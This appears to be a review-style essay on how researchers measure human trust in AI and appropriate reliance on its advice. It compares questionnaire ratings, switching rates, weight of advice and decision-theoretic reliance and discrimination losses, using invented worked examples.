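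The same reasoning applies to automation. Ida risks nothing by marking a 6 next to "I trust the system", but she could lose her job by letting the agent change live records. If she does the first and not the second, the questionnaire and the log are consistent, because the second is a harder test of trust.

A low correlation between ratings and reliance can be misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 people say they trust a system and 10 let it do a dangerous job, all of them among the 90. The responses fit a Guttman scale perfectly, but their correlation is only .11, lower than the average of .15 that Patton found between trust ratings and reliance. Her figure comes mostly from graded ratings and repeated choices, which limit the correlation less severely, so we can't assume that the difference in difficulty between stating trust and relying on a system fully explains it. Still, a correlation of .15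 does not prove that behaviour is a bad measure of trust.

The model uses an attitude inferred from behaviour to explain the same behaviour, which may seem circular, but it also makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. An estimate of Finn's trust from 20 tests should predict how often he relies on the system in the next 20. It should also predict his answers to a questionnaire, if the items are on the scale too. Lee and See's objection to defining trust as an act also has less force here, because the researcher infers Finn's attitude from many acts.

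### Tests whose order of difficulty changes

Kaiser and co-authors' approach requires the order of difficulty of the behaviours to be roughly the same for everyone. This is often plausible for environmental behaviour, since giving up a car is harder than recycling paper for nearly everybody. It is less plausible for reliance on automation, where the same test can be easy for one person and hard for another for reasons unrelated to trust.

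Suppose an expert and a novice both think a system will succeed with probability 0.90, and that success is worth 10. The expert would succeed by hand with probability 0.97, and relying on the system saves her effort worth 1. The novice would succeed by hand with probability 0.80, but he wants to practise, and relying would lose him practice worth 2 (*c* = −2). The table gives the advantage of relying for each.

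| | No loss from failure | Loss of 90 from failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | +0.3, relies | −6, declines |
| Novice | −1, declines | +8, relies |

The expert finds the high-stakes test harder than the low-stakes one, and the novice finds it easier. The expert relies only in the low-stakes test and the novice only in the high-stakes test, so their scores are equal, which happens to match their equal expectations. But if the researcher adds two more high-stakes tests of the same kind, the novice relies three times and the expert once. Adding two more low-stakes tests instead would reverse those counts. Their ranking depends on which tests the researcher chooses, even though both people take the same ones.

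Xie and colleagues found that a robot's apparent liking for risk attracted some people and put off others, which suggests that such reversals are a real danger. If tests differ in how daring the robot seems, risk-loving and cautious people could rank the tests in opposite orders. The chatbot study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues raises the same concern for comparisons between countries.

A researcher can check for the problem by estimating each test's difficulty separately for different groups, such as experts and novices. Percentages for the whole sample can hide the problem. If half the participants are like the expert and half are like the novice, 50% rely on the system in each test, so the two tests look equally difficult.

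The order of jobs can also change between systems. People may let a coding agent rewrite a module but not email a customer, and let an office assistant email a customer but not touch any code. Even if each system had a good scale of its own, the two scales would not show which system someone trusts more, because the difficulty of a job would depend on which system was doing it.

The drone experiment by Xie and colleagues comes close to the kind of series these methods need, because the same people made decisions in three related tasks. In the first task, a search, a capable drone succeeded every time in clear weather, 83% of the time in rain and 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. A less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in bad weather. Participants then decided whether to let the drone map terrain, which required the same ability but different priorities, and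 fight fires, which required a different ability but a similar attitude to risk. The researchers did not reveal the outcomes of these later decisions, so that people would not change their view of the drone as they went along, which is one of the main difficulties in estimating trust from many choices.

The results are less encouraging for a single scale of trust. Xie and colleagues suggest that people carry over their views of the drone's ability and of its intentions separately. Someone who thinks the drone is skilful but reckless might let it map terrain but keep it away from fires, while someone who thinks it is cautious but clumsy with a camera might do the reverse. To predict who will rely on the drone, a researcher would need separate scales for ability and intentions, and would have to know how much each matters in the task.

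A Chinese experiment, *AI与人谁更可信?*, uses a more uniform series. Its 148 participants played 20 rounds of the trust game with each of six partners, who were labelled as human or AI and returned money with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Because only the label and the return rate changed, a researcher could check whether people rank the human and AI partners in the same order. If they do, a comparison of trust in the two would at least have a common scale. People could also learn each partner's return rate over the 20 rounds, so their choices would reflect their initial trust more in the early rounds and what they had learned more in the later ones.

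## Measuring appropriate reliance instead of trust

Because trust is hard to infer from behaviour, some researchers prefer to leave it out of evaluations and report only what people did with a system's advice. That would be enough for many practical purposes. A hospital that buys a diagnostic aid, for example, mainly needs to know whether its doctors show what researchers call appropriate reliance, accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

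*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* takes a similar position, arguing that someone may trust a system highly because it usually agrees with them, without checking any of its answers. Their trust rating would not show whether they can tell its good advice from bad. The low average correlation between trust and reliance also suggests that ratings are a poor substitute for watching what people do.

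The review searched for work published since 2018 and found 729 results, of which 22 met its criteria. It excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so it can't show how common better measures are across the field. Nine of the 22 studies also asked participants about their trust. Twenty used laypeople, often recruited online, and about seven used a simulated AI.

### Weight of advice, agreement and switching

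For numerical judgements, researchers can use weight of advice, as in the earlier example of the house price. Suppose Ida estimates that a project will take 100 hours, a planning tool says 140, and she settles on 130:

weight of advice = (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75

Ida has moved three quarters of the way towards the tool's estimate. The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* prints the fraction upside down, which would give her a score of 1.33 and people who moved less even higher scores.

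Weight of advice doesn't show whether Ida was right to change her estimate. If the project takes 135 hours, the tool improved her estimate, but if it takes 90, the tool made it worse. An average over many estimates has the same problem. If half the advice is good, a person who adopts all the good advice and ignores the rest has an average weight of 0.5, and so does a person who always moves halfway toward the advice. Scharowski and colleagues add that explainable AI researchers had used weight of advice as an objective measure of trust, although it measures reliance.

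When there are only two possible answers, researchers often measure agreement and switching rates. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Neither rate accounts for whether the AI was right. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, eight of the 22 studies used each rate.

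In this invented example, Ida and Tom each judge whether 100 changes to a program contain a bug. They answer alone, then see the AI's verdict and answer again. Both agree with the AI from the start in 80 cases and keep those answers.

| | Ida | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Switching rate | 50% | 50% |
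| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Right answers after a disagreement | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Ida and Tom rely on the AI equally often, but only Ida relies on it appropriately. Tom would have done as well by tossing a coin whenever he and the AI disagreed. They could also give the AI the same trust rating, since it is right equally often for both.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to the AI's advice when it is correct. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first rejects the advice when it is wrong. Ida scores 90% on both and Tom 50%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that this framework defines appropriate reliance only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone.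 If Ida, Tom and the AI were all right in 76 of the 80 cases where they agreed, each would get 86 of 100 right alone. With the AI's help, Ida would get 94 and Tom would still get 86.

Ten of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* instead use an older approach that ignores first answers. It counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of right advice as under-reliance. In the four cases where Ida and the AI made the same mistake, she would have been wrong without the AI, but the older approach still counts her as over-relying. Her rate of over-reliance is then 5 out of 14, or 36%. Leaving out those four cases gives 1 out of 10, or 10%. The review's appendix divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives 1 out of 20, or 5%. A reader who compares "over-reliance" in two studies therefore has to check how each one calculated the rate.

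A single overall score can also be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that draws on several kinds of input. Adding written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI slightly more whether it was right or wrong. Following the AI more improves the overall score whenever most of the advice is right, even if nobody gets better at spotting mistakes.

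### Relying too often and relying in the wrong cases

Counting errors can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same person. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Nora rejects its advice in 10 of the 80 cases where it is right and accepts it in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong, so she makes 25 errors. Of these, 15 come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she relies on the AI too much. But she would have made only 20 errors by accepting all its advice, which suggests that she relies on it too little.

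Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe this contradiction in published research and propose a way to resolve it. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two recommendations, the person's own and the AI's, and always picks the one more likely to lead to a good outcome. A person over-relies if they choose the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they choose it less often. The comparison includes only cases where the person and the AI disagree, since otherwise there is no choice to make.

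Whether reliance counts as appropriate depends on whether researchers judge it by the outcome or by what the person could have known. Suppose a navigation aid has been right on 99 of 100 similar roads, and nothing about the next road looks unusual. A driver who follows the aid into a dead end has over-relied by the first standard but not by the second. The second standard is fairer to the driver but harder to apply, because researchers have to work out how likely the aid was to be right on that road.

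Guo and colleagues then divide the person's losses in two. Let B be the person's actual score and R the ideal decision-maker's score. R₀ is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does. Then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

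Reliance loss is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. In the 20 disagreements from the table, always following the AI gets 10 right, and so does never following it. Suppose careful reading always showed who was right, so that R is 20 and an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI half the time. Tom also follows it half the time, so his reliance loss is 0. His score is 10, so his discrimination loss is (20 − 10)/10 = 1. Ida's discrimination loss is 0.2.

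Suppose Finn faces the same 20 disagreements and follows the AI in 16 of them, including all 10 in which it is right. He gets 14 right, the most anyone could while following the AI 16 times. His discrimination loss is 0 and his reliance loss is 0.6. Finn needs to follow the AI less often. Telling Tom to do so wouldn't help, because Tom needs to learn which advice to reject.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. One was Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, in which more information from the AI seemed to increase trust. The AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better in every condition by always following it. Even an ideal decision-maker could have done only slightly better than the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can improve on each other.

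The second experiment, by Bansal and co-authors, used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, and the original researchers had suspected that this over-reliance explained why explanations brought no improvement. But reliance loss was very small. Nearly all the loss came from participants misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so making them trust it less would have achieved little.

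In the third experiment, by Fogliato and co-authors, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, while others made their own prediction first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

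Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires people to answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* asked for this first answer. If answering first changes how people rely on advice, their results may not apply to people who see the advice straight away, as users of Claude Code do when it asks for permission.

The framework is harder to apply when every case is different, as with hotel reviews, because researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the outcomes as though an ideal decision-maker could have foreseen them. This makes R too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss, though they report that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases, supported their conclusions. The framework also covers only a choice between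 two recommendations, so it doesn't cover Ida's 130 hours, which was neither her first estimate nor the tool's.

### What a reliance rate leaves out

A reliance rate measured in one test may not hold in another situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a right answer is worth the effort of checking. For example, they are less likely to over-rely when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. If Ida relied appropriately in 90% of her disagreements with an AI during an exercise, she might do better with live customer records because she would read more carefully, or worse because fear would lead her to reject good advice.

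Trust can matter before anyone uses a system. If half the nurses in a hospital refuse to try a new aid, they leave no record of accepting or rejecting its advice, so the reliance rate describes only the nurses who were willing to start. A manager who wants to know why the others refused has to ask them, and low trust in the aid is one plausible reason. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) points out that trust ratings predict willingness to rely on AI but do not measure how competently someone uses it.

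Knowing how much a user trusts an AI could also help during use. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that an AI should show supporting explanations when a user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that this would reduce rejection of good advice more than it would increase acceptance of bad advice. Such a system must estimate trust before the user decides, so it can't use their response to the current advice, although their earlier choices might help to predict their trust.

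Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only if they know which advice was right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If Tom asks a chatbot whether to leave his job and follows its suggestion, researchers cannot classify his decision as over-reliance or under-reliance. They can still measure whether he agreed with the chatbot and what he thinks of it. AI-written texts and programs raise a similar problem because they can be partly right, or good enough for one user but not for another.

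The choice between accepting and rejecting advice is also too simple to describe how people rely on AI agents. Ida decides which files the agent can access, whether to stop it when its plan changes, and whether to believe its report that the tests passed. Verí's review of 24 publications found no validated test for individuals that covers the whole range of such decisions. A user could score well on judging recommendations and still give an agent far more access than it needs.

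### Measuring both, or giving up on measuring trust

Scharowski and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure both trust and reliance and draw on existing models of how the two are related. Researchers who measure both can find that a change to a system affected one but not the other.

An early experiment shows why it is useful to measure both trust and reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The researchers might have called the information a success if they had used only a questionnaire, or a failure if they had recorded only whether users took the advice. The system's designers would need both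 results, because together they suggest that something other than users' opinion of its reliability made them reluctant to take its advice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also combined ratings with behaviour. People who rated their reliance on the AI more highly were more likely to follow its recommendations (r = .425), but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. They also tended to use the AI's explanations more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to give lower ratings. A count of accepted recommendations would not distinguish someone who accepted a recommendation because of the AI's explanation from someone who accepted it after looking at the evidence.

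Benk and colleagues doubt that adding a trust score helps much. They question what a 5 on a seven-point scale means and what a designer should do with it. The designer could choose whichever kind of explanation produces higher average trust, or require a minimum level of trust, but the score doesn't show which policy is sensible or what the minimum should be. More trust may be undesirable if the system is unreliable.

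Reliance measures have an advantage over trust scores when they express errors as lost payoff. Guo and colleagues do this, so a designer can see how much payoff people would gain by choosing better when to rely on the system. A raw switching rate lacks this advantage, because a rise of five percentage points could be good or bad, just like a higher trust score.

Benk and colleagues propose two approaches and illustrate them with an AI that looks for small bone fractures in a clinic's X-rays. One is to measure trust in every interaction between the AI and the people who deal with it, at several points in time, and combine the results, for example in a weighted average. This allows for the possibility that a patient may trust the doctor and the AI as a pair. But somebody has to choose the weights, for instance how much surgeons' trust counts compared with patients'.

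The other proposal is to stop trying to define and measure trust, and instead study things that help people use AI well, such as useful explanations and the ability to challenge a result. In the proposal's example, a patient without pain or swelling questions an AI's prediction of a fracture, and the doctor explains why such a small fracture might cause neither. Researchers could count the exchanges, time how long the two take to agree, and measure changes in the patient's confidence that the doctor and the AI are competent.

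The first two of these don't require a theory of trust. The patient's confidence, however, is another attitude that researchers would have to infer from answers, and it raises the same question about what a 5 means. Replacing the trust rating with a rating of something very similar doesn't remove that problem. Dropping the trust rating makes more sense when nobody will use it, for instance when a company only wants to know how many wrong diagnoses its doctors catch.

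### What a study has to report

Results about trust or reliance are hard to interpret if the stakes are unknown. Studies should report what participants could lose and whether the loss was real or imaginary, since the survey by Vereschak and colleagues found experiments in which participants were not vulnerable at all. If doctors accept 80% of an aid's advice about imaginary patients, readers need to know the patients were imaginary before applying that figure to a hospital ward.

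Readers also need to know what participants had learned about the system's reliability. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Wang and co-authors examined an aid for identifying targets in combat. People who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not.

A study should also describe what participants could do instead of relying on the system, how well they did it alone, and how much time or effort it took. Someone who rejects an AI's translation because they speak the language fluently has made a different choice from someone who rejects it and has to leave the page blank. Asking participants for their own answers before showing them the system's gives an estimate of their skill, but researchers should report that they did this, because answering first may have changed what participants did next.

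Researchers should state what they measured. Bauhs and Cooke defined trust calibration as the relation between users' reliance and the system's reliability, even though they found that the same information could affect users' confidence and advice-taking differently. A clearer report might read: "We measured how often participants switched to the aid's advice, but we did not measure their trust in it. When they disagreed with the aid, they switched in 70% of cases where its advice was right and 40% of cases where it was wrong. They had no money at stake, did not know the aid's accuracy and could answer by hand in about a minute."
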